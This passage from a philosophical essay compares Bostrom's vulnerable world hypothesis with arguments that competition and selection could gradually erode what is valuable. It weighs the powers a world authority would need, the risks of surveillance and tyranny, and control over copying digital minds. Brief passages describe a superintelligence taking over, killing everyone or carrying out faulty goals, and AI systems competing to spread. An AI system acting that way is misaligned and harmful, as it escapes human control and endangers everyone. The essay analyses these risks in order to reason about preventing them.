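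Ronn, in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, extends this idea to life as a whole. He uses the term "kamikaze mutations" for adaptations that spread and then destroy the population that carries them. When starving, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms colonies that share resources. Free-riders that consume without contributing then evolve, and eventually the colony dies out. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that released oxygen poisoned many organisms around them. Ronn adds that the draws from the urn are not random, because competition for scarce resources may favour ever darker balls.

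His best evidence concerns single colonies or species, and he accepts that none of it shows a mutation that could end all life. When a reader asked for the strongest objection to his hypothesis, he answered that if life is diverse enough, no kamikaze mutant can easily kill all of it, and the survivors' populations should stabilize again.

The dead ends also differ from the future that Bostrom feared in 2004, because the spiders and bacteria die of their own success while the Mindless Outsourcers prosper. Bostrom set aside sudden disasters and cases where evolution makes life simpler, and asked what could go wrong while complexity kept growing. The footnote therefore shows that selection can reward self-destruction, but it gives no example of selection that removes everything valuable and leaves a thriving population.

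### Temptation and replacement

Ronn does not distinguish between the two problems. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* uses "coordination problems", "race to the bottom" and "the tragedy of the commons" as alternative names for selection pressures that produce short-sighted behaviour. This hides a difference in how the damage spreads.

A Type-2b vulnerability requires a damaging action that tempts most people by offering something they want, such as money, status or convenience. Bostrom observes that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive or cut down trees did so.

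Harmful selection can start with a tiny minority. Suppose that 999 people in every 1,000 refuse the damaging action on principle. In Bostrom's example of an action that saves people part of their income, this is enough to save civilization. Under selection, it only delays the harm, because if the remaining one in 1,000 passes on the habit, and this group keeps growing even slightly faster than everyone else, it will eventually be the majority.

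Selection can work even on things that have no motives, such as strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions as DNA does. RNA can copy itself, and short strands copy faster than long ones, so selection favours shorter and shorter strands. They can shrink to as few as 218 chemical units, which is too short to carry any useful instructions. Biologists call the result Spiegelman's Monster. Ronn thinks that early life probably escaped it when membranes formed around longer strands and protected them from the faster copiers.

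The difference also affects whether survivors would want to change the outcome. People who survived a ruined climate would know what they had lost and might vote for a remedy. But Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors want. Even if they later gained the power to stop competing and choose their future, they would do so with values that competition had already altered. A population that selection had adapted to joyless work might see nothing wrong with its situation.

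However, the prospect of being replaced can tempt individuals to change themselves. According to the appendix of *Existential Risks*, uploads that foresee how their population will evolve can modify themselves straight away instead of waiting to be outcompeted. An upload might dislike outsourcing and still adopt it for fear of falling behind. Because nearly everyone has that fear, a few enthusiasts can give the whole population a reason to copy them. Harmful selection has then produced the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability, and it might do so within years, whereas replacement alone would take centuries.

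### Bangs and whimpers

Bostrom describes his 2004 scenarios as a world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", a phrase from T. S. Eliot. He had already defined "bang" and "whimper" as technical terms in *Existential Risks*. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that makes intelligent life extinct. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a minute part of what it could have had. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never reach its potential. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.

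The standard vulnerable world hypothesis uses a different measure, with a threshold set in deaths (15 per cent of humanity) or lost output. The two measures can disagree in both directions:

| Outcome | Devastation? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 20 per cent of humanity, and civilization recovers | Yes | No |
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Output grows while conscious beings are gradually replaced | No | Yes |

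The spread of farming shows how much the standard measure, which counts deaths and output, can miss. Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, so by that measure farming looks like an enormous success. Yet it ended the way of life of nearly all hunter-gatherers, perhaps without any single generation seeing anything that qualified as devastation.

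Harmful selection and extreme global warming both develop slowly, since greenhouse gases take decades to accumulate. But the small harms of extreme warming eventually cause mass death or economic collapse, whereas those of a whimper may never do so, because each generation can be larger and richer than the last.

A slow process can also require an early decision. *Existential Risks* warns that near-term choices may put civilization on a path that leads inevitably to a whimper, and that the only feasible protection may be to prevent the process from starting. Harmful selection resembles a black ball in this respect, because a black ball cannot be returned to the urn once it has been drawn.

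Bostrom does consider one kind of gradual loss in the 2019 paper. If people are dying of old age, for example, and more advanced technology could save them, value is constantly being lost. He calls this possibility the "bleeding world hypothesis" and says that, if it is true, natural processes may cause most of the devastation. This is a looser use of "devastation" than his formal definition allows. But he treats the bleeding world as a separate hypothesis, and it concerns natural losses.

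Replacing the standard hypothesis with its existential-risk version would bring whimpers in, but it would also replace deaths and lost output, which can be measured, with "blighting", which depends on a view of what is valuable. The appendix to *Existential Risks* leaves one important case open. According to the appendix, if property rights were almost perfectly enforced, the decline of those with unproductive "hobbies" might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost.

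### A mob, an economy and a race

Bostrom's "runaway mob" kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. He treats it as a Type-2b vulnerability, and nearly everyone has a strong incentive to join because they want to stay alive. But it is also a clear case of selection, since joining spreads as the mob converts or kills everyone who has not joined, whether or not anyone likes the result.

The mob would quickly cross the threshold for devastation. If it began with 100 people and doubled every month, it would reach all 8 billion in a little over two years. If one person in six refused and died, the deaths would exceed 15 per cent of the population, so in this case both arguments are about the same disaster.

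Bostrom adds that technology could change how easily such "bad social equilibria" form and how hard they are to reform. The self-enforcing moral code that he counts as a possible singleton would spread in a similar way. A mob that had absorbed everyone and could keep enforcing its rule might itself become a singleton, in which case ending competition would preserve the harm.

Firms that hand more and more decisions to machines are harder to classify. Suppose one firm lets software set its prices and choose its suppliers, and this lowers its costs. Some rivals copy it to protect their profits, which is ordinary temptation, and those that refuse go bankrupt, which is selection. Output probably rises, so the process need not cause anything like devastation.

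Bostrom remarks that we value corporations only for what they do for conscious beings, and close them without regret when they stop being useful. The disappearance of firms run by people would therefore not in itself be the loss he fears. The danger comes later, if the firms that replace them end up serving nobody. Until then, their owners, customers and governments can still change the rules. Assadi does not count a market that people deliberately set up as an evolutionary future. It would come closer to one if each government wanted to restrain its firms but held back for fear that other countries would gain.

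Such a process could also end suddenly. Humanity gets much of its food from a few productive crops, such as wheat, rice, maize and soya. Relying on them has greatly increased the supply of calories but left the food system very vulnerable to extreme weather and new diseases, according to SciTechDaily, reporting on research into "evolutionary traps" by Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and his colleagues. An economy whose firms had all adopted the same efficient software might be fragile in the same way. Competition would have produced the weakness slowly, but a single failure could cause the devastation.

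In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have a reason to do something devastating, so a race between AI developers falls outside Type-2b at first. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. A developer that launches early doesn't want a catastrophe, but it exposes everyone else to the risk of one.

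Selection would affect this race too, because careful developers would fall behind and the leaders would increasingly be those that took risks. The kind of disaster that followed would depend on the AI that was built. *Existential Risks* classes a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone as a bang, and one that takes over and carries out faulty goals as a shriek. If no system took over and many AI systems kept competing to spread, the result could be a whimper. The race could therefore lead either to the kind of vulnerability Bostrom described in 2019 or to the future he described in 2004, depending on whether anyone survived the first stage.

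### Assadi's reply on collective action

The objection that these are all one problem also applies to Assadi's concept of an evolutionary future. Perhaps every extinction risk involves a collective action problem, in which individuals gain by doing what harms the group. Such problems prevent nuclear disarmament and contribute to the dangers of pandemics and climate change. Even an asteroid might kill everyone because no country wants to pay for protection against it, which is a global public good. If competition causes all of these, extinction might seem to be an evolutionary future.

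Assadi replies that uncontrolled competition may well continue if humanity does not become extinct soon. Assadi reserves the term "evolutionary future" for that case, so the probability of an evolutionary future does not include scenarios in which humanity soon becomes extinct.

This prevents double counting and shows how the two dangers interact. For instance, a 20 per cent risk of extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI lowers a 34 per cent chance of an evolutionary future to 27 per cent. If better precautions halve that risk to 10 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future rises to 31 per cent, because civilization is more likely to last long enough to have one. The chance of either disaster still falls from 47 to 41 per cent.

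But his reply shows only that the outcomes differ, not that the causes do, and Assadi himself says that preventing an evolutionary future can be seen as a collective action problem. His category also overlaps with Type-2b more than harmful selection does. He says that an evolutionary future may involve changes in what actors prefer, changes in which kinds of actor dominate, or large externalities, meaning harms that fall on others. Extreme global warming that killed a fifth of humanity would be such an externality, and his rule about extinction would not exclude it because most people would survive.

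Harmful selection, in the narrower sense, means that one kind of agent or practice displaces another. It overlaps with the standard vulnerable world hypothesis mainly where the displacement is violent, as with the mob, or leads to a later collapse. The existential-risk version of the hypothesis covers much more harmful selection, but only where the harmful course is the default and the loss is bad enough to count as blighting. On either version, the selection argument does not cover a lone attacker with an easily made weapon, because such a person needs no rivals or successors to do harm. Conversely, a world without such a weapon could still lose everything of value while its population and output grew.

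## Whether the same powers would solve both

Bostrom's two arguments address different problems, but both end with an authority that has no rivals. What such an authority can prevent depends on its powers. The power to stop someone from releasing a plague, for example, may not stop an economy from gradually losing its conscious minds. The comparison below, which Bostrom does not make himself, treats lone attackers and rival states separately because they call for different powers.

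| | Lone attacker (Type-1) | Rival states (Type-2a) | Harmful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must watch | What individuals do, and with what materials | Weapons, factories and armed forces | Ownership, copying and outsourcing |
| Tolerable failures | Almost none | Almost none | Many, if it corrects them before they spread |
| Time to respond | Perhaps hours or days | Short in a crisis, years for disarmament | Centuries for families and firms, perhaps months for digital minds |
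| Length of the mandate | Until a defence exists, if one ever does | As long as states could rebuild the weapon | As long as new competitors can arise |
| Reach | Every country | Every state able to make the weapon | Anywhere a competitor could expand, including space |
| Instruments | Surveillance, interception, arrest | Inspection, disarmament, force | Taxes, subsidies, ownership limits, bans on some types of agent |
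| How widely people condemn the conduct | Almost universally | Widely, though governments excuse their own weapons | Hardly at all, since it is useful and often popular |

### How many failures each job allows

Bostrom points out that even well-run states have never eliminated rape and murder, and societies survive this. They might not survive similar failures of policing if a devastating weapon were easy to make. Suppose that all 8,000 people in his apocalyptic residual tried to use such a weapon and that a single success would ruin civilization. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. If ruin took 100 successful attacks, a force that missed one attempt in 100 would probably be good enough. How much power the police need therefore depends heavily on how much harm each attack does, which nobody can know in advance.

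A tax can fail far more often. Suppose the authority taxes away a growth advantage of 1 per cent a year, but the owners of 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth escape the tax completely and teach their heirs to do the same. By the earlier arithmetic, they would need about 690 years to own half of everything. The authority has centuries to find them, but it can't ignore them forever, because the tax now selects for skill at evading it.

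Digital minds would give an authority much less time to respond. If a group of copies doubled every ten days while the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 200 days. An authority that checked its tax records once a year might be too late.

### The consent gap

The vulnerability argument supports policing only against acts that are, in Bostrom's words, "very strongly disapproved of by a very large supermajority of the population". He adds that powerful domestic groups, weighted by their power, must disapprove as well. Destroying a city easily meets both conditions, since ministers and business owners want to prevent it as much as other people do.

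Outsourcing meets neither condition, because it saves people time and money. The people who gained most from it would also have the most money to spend on opposing a tax. Under the selection argument, an authority would therefore have to restrain lawful and popular conduct because of what it may lead to many generations later.

That objection is not decisive, because governments often tax things that people like, such as petrol. Someone might outsource every day and still vote to tax it, just as the woman in the income example would vote to give up 300 dollars if everyone else had to do the same. An ordinary majority can pass such a tax. But the tax needs its own justification, because it lacks the near-unanimous support that makes it easy to justify stopping mass murder. Someone who accepts the whole vulnerability argument can consistently vote against the tax.

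The tax also needs a definition of a life worth having. Assadi suggests that competition could make digital minds focus better, take more joy in their work or be more afraid of doing it badly. One official might class a mind that worked without a break and loved it as eudaemonic, while another might see it as a victim of the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario. A world authority would have to choose between these views for people of every religion and culture.

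Bostrom's version reduces the difficulty. He would leave harmless non-eudaemonic agents alone, since many would be useful, and act only against those that threatened to shrink the resources available to eudaemonic ones. Officials would then have to predict which agents would expand, and such predictions are easier to dispute than a finding that someone has committed a crime.

Digital minds could also undermine the supermajority condition. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about living alongside conscious machines, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the principle of one person, one vote. If all 8 billion people opposed some act, about 81 million copies of a single supporter would bring the opposition below 99 per cent.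 An upload whose copies doubled in number every ten days could reach that many in about nine months. The consent that justifies preventive policing would then depend on control over copying, which is a power the selection argument is meant to justify.

### Two tests

Suppose the whole world adopts the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears cameras and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. The cameras record a woman letting a program choose her job, answer her friends and manage her money. None of this is a crime, so the software raises no alert. If she becomes an upload, the system detects even less, because it was designed to monitor hands and objects. Engineers could extend it into computers, where it would record every purchase of arithmetic or language skills, but the officers would still have no reason to intervene.

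Lawmakers could give them one by banning outsourcing. But the system is affordable only if alerts are rare, and people might outsource hundreds of tasks a day. Automatic fines would be more practical than arrests, but an automatic fine on a common activity is a tax.

The Panopticon might even increase outsourcing. People need a great deal of trust to let a stranger's software make their decisions, and Bostrom expects the Panopticon to make them more trusting by reducing crime.

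Suppose that the world has no Panopticon but taxes uncompromising competitors, meaning agents that sacrifice everything else in order to spread. They pay 1 per cent of their wealth each year, and the authority uses the money to subsidize minds that keep up friendship, art and play. This policy would do little to stop a man who is planning to release a disease. Even if the tax applied to him, he would owe only 50 dollars a year on savings of 5,000 dollars, and if he keeps up an art he may qualify for the subsidy instead.

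A higher tax rate wouldn't stop someone who plans a single attack and doesn't care about profit, because the tax works by making a way of life less profitable over many years. Taxing laboratory equipment might discourage some attackers, but the apocalyptic residual consists by definition of people who would act even at great loss to themselves. Tax records might not help the police either if the attacker uses ordinary materials.

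Bans on types of agent come closer to dealing with an individual attacker. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could prohibit the creation of minds with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans. This would reduce the number of potential attackers among digital minds, but it would not affect humans already alive or minds that became dangerous after their creation.

Neither a police force nor a tax on ways of life could do the other's job, and giving either one the powers it lacks would amount to creating the other. A government's success at one job would therefore be poor evidence that it would succeed at the other. Even if its police prevented every attack for a century, that would show little about whether it could design a fair tax on ways of life.

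### Temporary and permanent mandates

Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable or when civilization loses the ability to make the weapon. A cheap and effective vaccine, for example, might end the need for strict policing against one engineered disease. But Bostrom accepts that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may have no defence. The world would then be permanently vulnerable unless technology went backwards, and even that might not help if old bombs survived.

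A mandate to guard against one known weapon can have an end date. Bostrom's standby surveillance system is meant to guard against whatever people invent next, so its mandate can't have one until dangerous invention stops.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, discuss the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. They attribute the fall to the emergence of a world system of governance, by which they mean global institutions that reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with recognized authority and help states cooperate. If this system is what keeps the risk low, the risk may return when the system ends, so a temporary authority may not be enough.

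They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a thousand years is only 16 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world system cut the risk to 1 per cent a century:

| How long the system lasts | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| It never forms | 16 per cent |
| 200 years, after which the old risk returns | 23 per cent |
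| 1,000 years | 90 per cent |

A temporary system helps much more if people use the time to develop lasting defences. Without those defences, the authority would have to continue indefinitely, even under the vulnerability argument.

Suppressing harmful selection is less likely to have a natural stopping point, because taxing one type of competitor out of existence does not prevent the next from appearing. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem would return each time civilizations from different planets met.

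One possible end would come in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. A civilization could then ignore distant competitors. A much earlier possibility is that AI systems with fixed goals would take over enforcing laws. Assadi observes that such systems need not age, and that people might be able to reset them if their goals drifted. That could stop values from changing, but it would do so by making the authority permanent.

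The two mandates also differ in what happens if they lapse. If the police stopped looking for makers of an easily made plague for one week, someone might release it in that time. If a tax that cancelled a 1 per cent growth advantage lapsed for ten years, competitors who had owned half of all wealth would own about 52.5 per cent, and a temporarily higher tax could reverse the change. Voters could therefore safely have the right to renew or reject the selection policy every decade if competitors grew slowly, but it would not be safe to give them the same right over policing while a Type-1 vulnerability was open. If digital minds were copying themselves every few days, a ten-year gap in the selection policy could be disastrous too.

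### How far the authority must reach

Policing against a lone attacker has to cover every country. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their current controls on staff who handle dangerous microbes, so a bad actor could "shop around" for the most lenient country. A company could do the same to find somewhere to run untaxed digital minds.

Suppressing harmful selection also requires control over space, so a government of Earth alone would not be enough. Most of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to them could quickly outgrow societies without access and eventually leave them powerless in a conflict.

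Bostrom describes how a singleton might keep control over distant colonies for millions of years. It would give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. The checks would become stricter as technology improved, and the singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until the method was reliable. Bostrom regards this as a technical problem that a very advanced civilization could solve. Politically, though, deciding what every future settler wants is a much greater power than stopping settlers from releasing a disease.

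### Powers that both jobs need

Both jobs require an authority that can bind unwilling states. A state that refuses to police its laboratories endangers everyone, and one that refuses to tax uncompromising competitors may eventually outgrow the others. Existing institutions mostly rely on weaker pressure. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build nuclear weapons.

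He also describes a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues for climate treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum when it signed and lose it if it broke the agreement. This might work where the benefit of cheating is modest and predictable, but it would work less well against selection, where the benefit keeps growing. A country that grows 1 percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would is about twice as rich after 70 years, so a fixed deposit would gradually stop deterring it. A deposit also would not restrain a government that expected to destroy its only rival by striking first.

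The second shared power is checking that others comply. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a private computer with full access to its contents, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of the inspection. If the mind's source code were public, everyone could verify how it worked. A single inspection could cover both the design of a deadly virus and illegally copied minds.

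Collecting a tax would require more information than detecting a crime. An inspector only has to learn whether a crime is taking place, but a tax office has to know how much each owner has outsourced and what they own, and it has to keep records from year to year. If an authority added taxation to its inspections, people would therefore lose much of the privacy that inspectors who forget what they see offer.

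If rival states build a machine to enforce a treaty, one side might hide a flaw in it, as the warhead-checking contest showed. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less technically skilled side design the machine and the more skilled side inspect it, since the less skilled side would find it harder to hide a flaw from the other. This method fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough machine. It could serve an arms treaty or a tax treaty equally well.

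If digital minds ever exist, the most important power that would help with both problems is control over who may copy which minds. Copying would speed up harmful selection and could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's estimate of the residual assumes that dangerous people arise one at a time, but copying a destructive mind could turn one attacker into a thousand in ten doublings. Bostrom and Shulman add that groups of minds might be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Threatening to punish individuals would not deter such groups, so the law might have to target their creators or the goal itself.

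A limit on copying would be hard to enforce and might be unjust. Bostrom and Shulman say society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned computers. The spread of open-weight AI models gives some idea of how hard it is to control copies once they are public. The limit might be unjust because copies might have rights. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the possibility that mass-produced minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. A limit on copying would prevent some of those minds from existing, perhaps for the benefit of beings with weaker claims.

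### Whether a minimal singleton could do both

Bostrom says a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It need not ban experiments, because it could intervene later if one turned out badly. Intervening later suits harmful selection much better than a Type-1 vulnerability, where the first harmful result may be too destructive to leave a chance to intervene.

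A self-enforcing moral code, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, might suppress harmful selection but fail to stop a lone attacker. If people who followed the code refused to trade with uncompromising competitors, those competitors would grow more slowly, and no government would have to collect a tax. But a lone attacker who worked in secret would face no penalty until after the attack, and might be willing to lose everything.

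Jebari and Adler describe another limited design, by the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney. He would avoid a centralized world state and divide control over weapons of mass destruction among several authorities, all of which would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Requiring them all to agree is a good safeguard against dangerous actions but a bad one when delay is the danger, such as when police have hours to stop an attack. It also suits taxation poorly, because any authority that profited from untaxed competitors could block the tax. Deudney's design therefore deals with rival states but leaves the problems in the other two columns of the first table largely unsolved.

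The superintelligent machine that Bostrom imagines is the most plausible candidate for solving both problems, because it could watch workshops, inspect computers and adjust taxes without a large bureaucracy. He imagines that people would barely notice it in daily life, but that would be only because it seldom needed to act. It would still have to see nearly everything that everyone did to stop a lone attacker, and it would need power over property and reproduction to control selection.

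A less powerful singleton might not last. In a world where any citizen could destroy a city, an authority without preventive policing could not protect its supremacy for long. Bostrom also argues that a stable singleton must manage its internal competition, or some of its citizens may eventually become strong enough to overturn its constitution. If both dangers are real, an authority created to deal with one would eventually need the powers to deal with the other, whether or not its founders had agreed to those powers.

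## Objections to preventive policing, tested on both arguments

An authority that suppressed harmful selection might not need the cameras and early arrests of the High-tech Panopticon. But it would still have to classify people and minds and overrule some of their choices, and it would have no rivals to restrain it. Objections to the Panopticon may therefore apply to such an authority too, and some apply more strongly.

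### False alarms

If a single screening of the world's 8 billion people identified all 8,000 members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would still flag about 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each member. Few real tests are that accurate.

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people accused | Innocent people per plotter |
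|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 per cent | 80,000 | 10 |

To stay within Bostrom's figure of a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter, the screening could wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of people. Because the Panopticon would watch everyone continuously rather than screen them once, keeping to 800,000 innocent prisoners a year would mean making a mistake about each person at most once in 10,000 years on average.

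The ratio gets worse if few of the 8,000 are active at the same time. If only 80 of them were preparing an attack in a given year, a system that looked for preparations with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would accuse 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

The best reply is that an alert need not lead to prison, because officers would investigate it first. If officers cleared 99 of every 100 innocent people whom the software flagged, the 8 million false accusations would fall to 80,000, or ten per plotter. Bostrom also mentions a milder response to weak suspicion: keeping suspects away from the equipment and materials they would need.

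But officers who clear innocent people will also clear some plotters. If they wrongly released 1 per cent of the plotters, 80 would go free, and in the worst Type-1 cases one is enough to devastate civilization. If the police required stronger evidence before making an arrest, they would arrest fewer innocent people but miss more plots. They could reduce both errors only if they had better evidence.

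Cremer and Kemp (2024) write in *Democratising Risk* that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is not decisive, because security services may keep their successes secret and no American programme has watched people as closely as the Panopticon would. But such attacks are rare, which makes any system hard to test. To show that it missed fewer than one attempt in 800,000, its builders would have to test it on hundreds of thousands of attempts. They could stage these, but real plotters might behave differently.

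A tax on outsourcing largely avoids this problem because it targets something common. If half the world's people outsourced and the tax office billed 1 per cent of the rest by mistake, it would wrongly bill 40 million people, but only one for every hundred it billed correctly. The office could also refund the money, whereas nobody can give a prisoner back the lost years. And it could wait for good evidence, because a slow-growing competitor missed this year would be only slightly larger next year.

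Banning dangerous kinds of mind brings back the problem of false positives. If one new digital mind in a million would become a ruthless competitor, and a test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others, officials would forbid about 1,000 harmless minds for each dangerous one. Errors therefore do much more harm when officials suppress selection by deciding which minds may exist than when they do it through taxes.

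### Whether repression creates its own enemies

Ćirković argues that a police system may enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor. She later works at a military radio base, where she receives a message from another planet urging humans to stay silent. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites an invasion.

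Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually strengthen surveillance and policing, society becomes more totalitarian, and this radicalizes more people, making civilization more vulnerable than before. He would rather try to deradicalize potential attackers, which could buy time even if it didn't reach them all.

The evidence for this effect is thin, because a believable path to terrorism in a novel doesn't show how many people take it. In the same novel, an American billionaire becomes Ye's ally through radical environmentalism, without having lived under a totalitarian government. Real opponents of Soviet repression, such as Alexander Solzhenitsyn and Andrei Sakharov, criticized the regime without turning against humanity. Ćirković himself suggests that people who oppose totalitarian rule may have a moral core that makes them easier to win back.

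Even if the effect is real, it outweighs the benefit of policing only when the policing is poor. A system that stops half of all attacks still reduces the number that succeed unless the residual at least doubles, and one that stops 99 per cent does so unless the residual grows a hundredfold. The objection is strongest against a mediocre system, which may anger as many people as a good one. There is less room for error if a single attack could ruin civilization. If the residual doubled to 16,000, the police could miss only about one attempt in 1.6 million, instead of one in 800,000.

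A tax on ruthless competitors would probably anger fewer people than cameras in every home. Someone who resented the tax could evade it, which is easier than taking revenge. But a tax selects for skilful evaders. Policing mostly avoids this problem because a plotter who escapes the police either attacks or gives up, and seldom trains a successor.

The authority could still contain evasion if it found evasion faster than it grew. If untaxed wealth grew 1 per cent a year faster than taxed wealth, and inspectors brought 2 per cent of it back into the tax system each year, the ratio of untaxed to taxed wealth would halve in about 70 years. But if illegal digital minds doubled every ten days, inspectors would have to find about 7 per cent of them every day to keep their number steady. Inspectors would also find the careless ones first, so the rest would be harder to catch.

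In a footnote, Ćirković observes that totalitarian control would arguably work best against Type-2b vulnerabilities, because intrusive surveillance would probably detect anything that took a long time or involved many people acting together. Harmful selection also takes a long time and involves many people, so the regime best able to suppress it might be one of the worst to live under.

### Permanent misrule

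A world authority might begin well and become tyrannical later. Bostrom warns that a pernicious ideology or a special interest group might capture a world government, and that its rulers might then forbid any experiment that could reveal a better way to live. In the 2005 note, he adds that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable by preventing any internal challenge.

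A footnote to the 2019 paper considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to stay in power. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could prevent both. Bostrom takes some comfort from the thought that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since they could hold power without it and would be rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living. This reasoning assumes that the rulers care about little except power and wealth.

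In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why the absence of rivals matters so much. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Mao's China 65 million. Yet none of these regimes stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

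He thinks it was mostly luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was most secure when millions of their subjects were starving. The Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders were unwilling to continue. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy.

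Caplan's main explanation is that these leaders could see richer and happier countries elsewhere. A totalitarian regime can cut itself off from the world, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind until they are strong enough to remove it. So it must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or risk defeat. A world government would not face this choice, because its leaders would have nothing better to compare their system with and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

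Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years, and then lasting at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. He admits that these are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But if 25 per cent is right, a world government would have to cut the risk of other, equally bad disasters by about 25 percentage points to offset this danger.

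Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic but might not stay that way. Bostrom also suggested that one country might conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If Bostrom is right that a country could do this, refusing to create a world authority doesn't guarantee that there will never be one.

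Caplan's argument applies especially strongly to selection suppression, because the competition that restrains bad governments also undermines the policy. Governments that compete for people and capital have a reason to treat their citizens well. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes the related point that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". But the same freedom to leave lets the owners of fast-growing firms move to a country that does not tax them. An authority that removes this option to protect valuable ways of life also removes it for people fleeing the authority's own misrule.

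Bostrom's partial answer is that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies within it. People could then move between regions with different laws while paying the same basic taxes everywhere. Their freedom to move would put pressure on regional governments but not on the singleton, which could abolish the regions if they became an embarrassment.

The selection argument may also call for the more dangerous powers. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The regime's real weakness was that hidden doubters could rise to the top of the party. Caplan worries more about technologies that would remove this weakness, such as brain scans that reveal private thoughts, drugs that make people docile, longer lives for rulers, and state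 control over which children are born.

Caplan estimates that cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits would put the risk of lasting world totalitarianism at 3 per cent if parents could use it freely and at 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively. Selection suppression regulates something very similar when it controls which digital minds may be copied. Officials who can ban psychopathic minds can also ban independent-minded ones. Taxes on outsourcing would not give them that power. By Caplan's reasoning, control over copying might do more than cameras to make a tyranny permanent.

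Caplan prefers freedom for individuals and close scrutiny of governments. He expects that parents would want such different things for their children that free choice would preserve human diversity. This is plausible for a few generations, but over many generations the families or copies that multiplied fastest would make up a growing share of the population, whatever everyone else chose. If Bostrom's second argument is right, the freedom that protects people from tyranny would gradually remove the diversity Caplan wants to preserve.

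Digital minds would also weaken another protection against bad rulers, which is that they eventually die. Stalin and Mao ruled until their deaths, but an uploaded ruler might never die. So the technology that would make harmful selection fast enough to be urgent could also keep a bad ruler in office indefinitely.

### What constant surveillance does to people

Surveillance can cause harm even if no tyrant controls it. Bostrom warns that people who believe everything they say and do is on record may become guarded and "blandly conventional", and that those with unusual lives or unpopular beliefs could no longer hide behind anonymity. The greater trust between strangers that he hopes for might also be worth less than trust that people have earned, and it might disappear if the system failed.

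Fear also stops information from reaching rulers. Caplan recalls that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. Caplan blames this partly on the concentration of power in one man and partly on fear, because reporting bad news under such regimes is close to disloyalty. He concludes that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but better at responding to those they take seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast.

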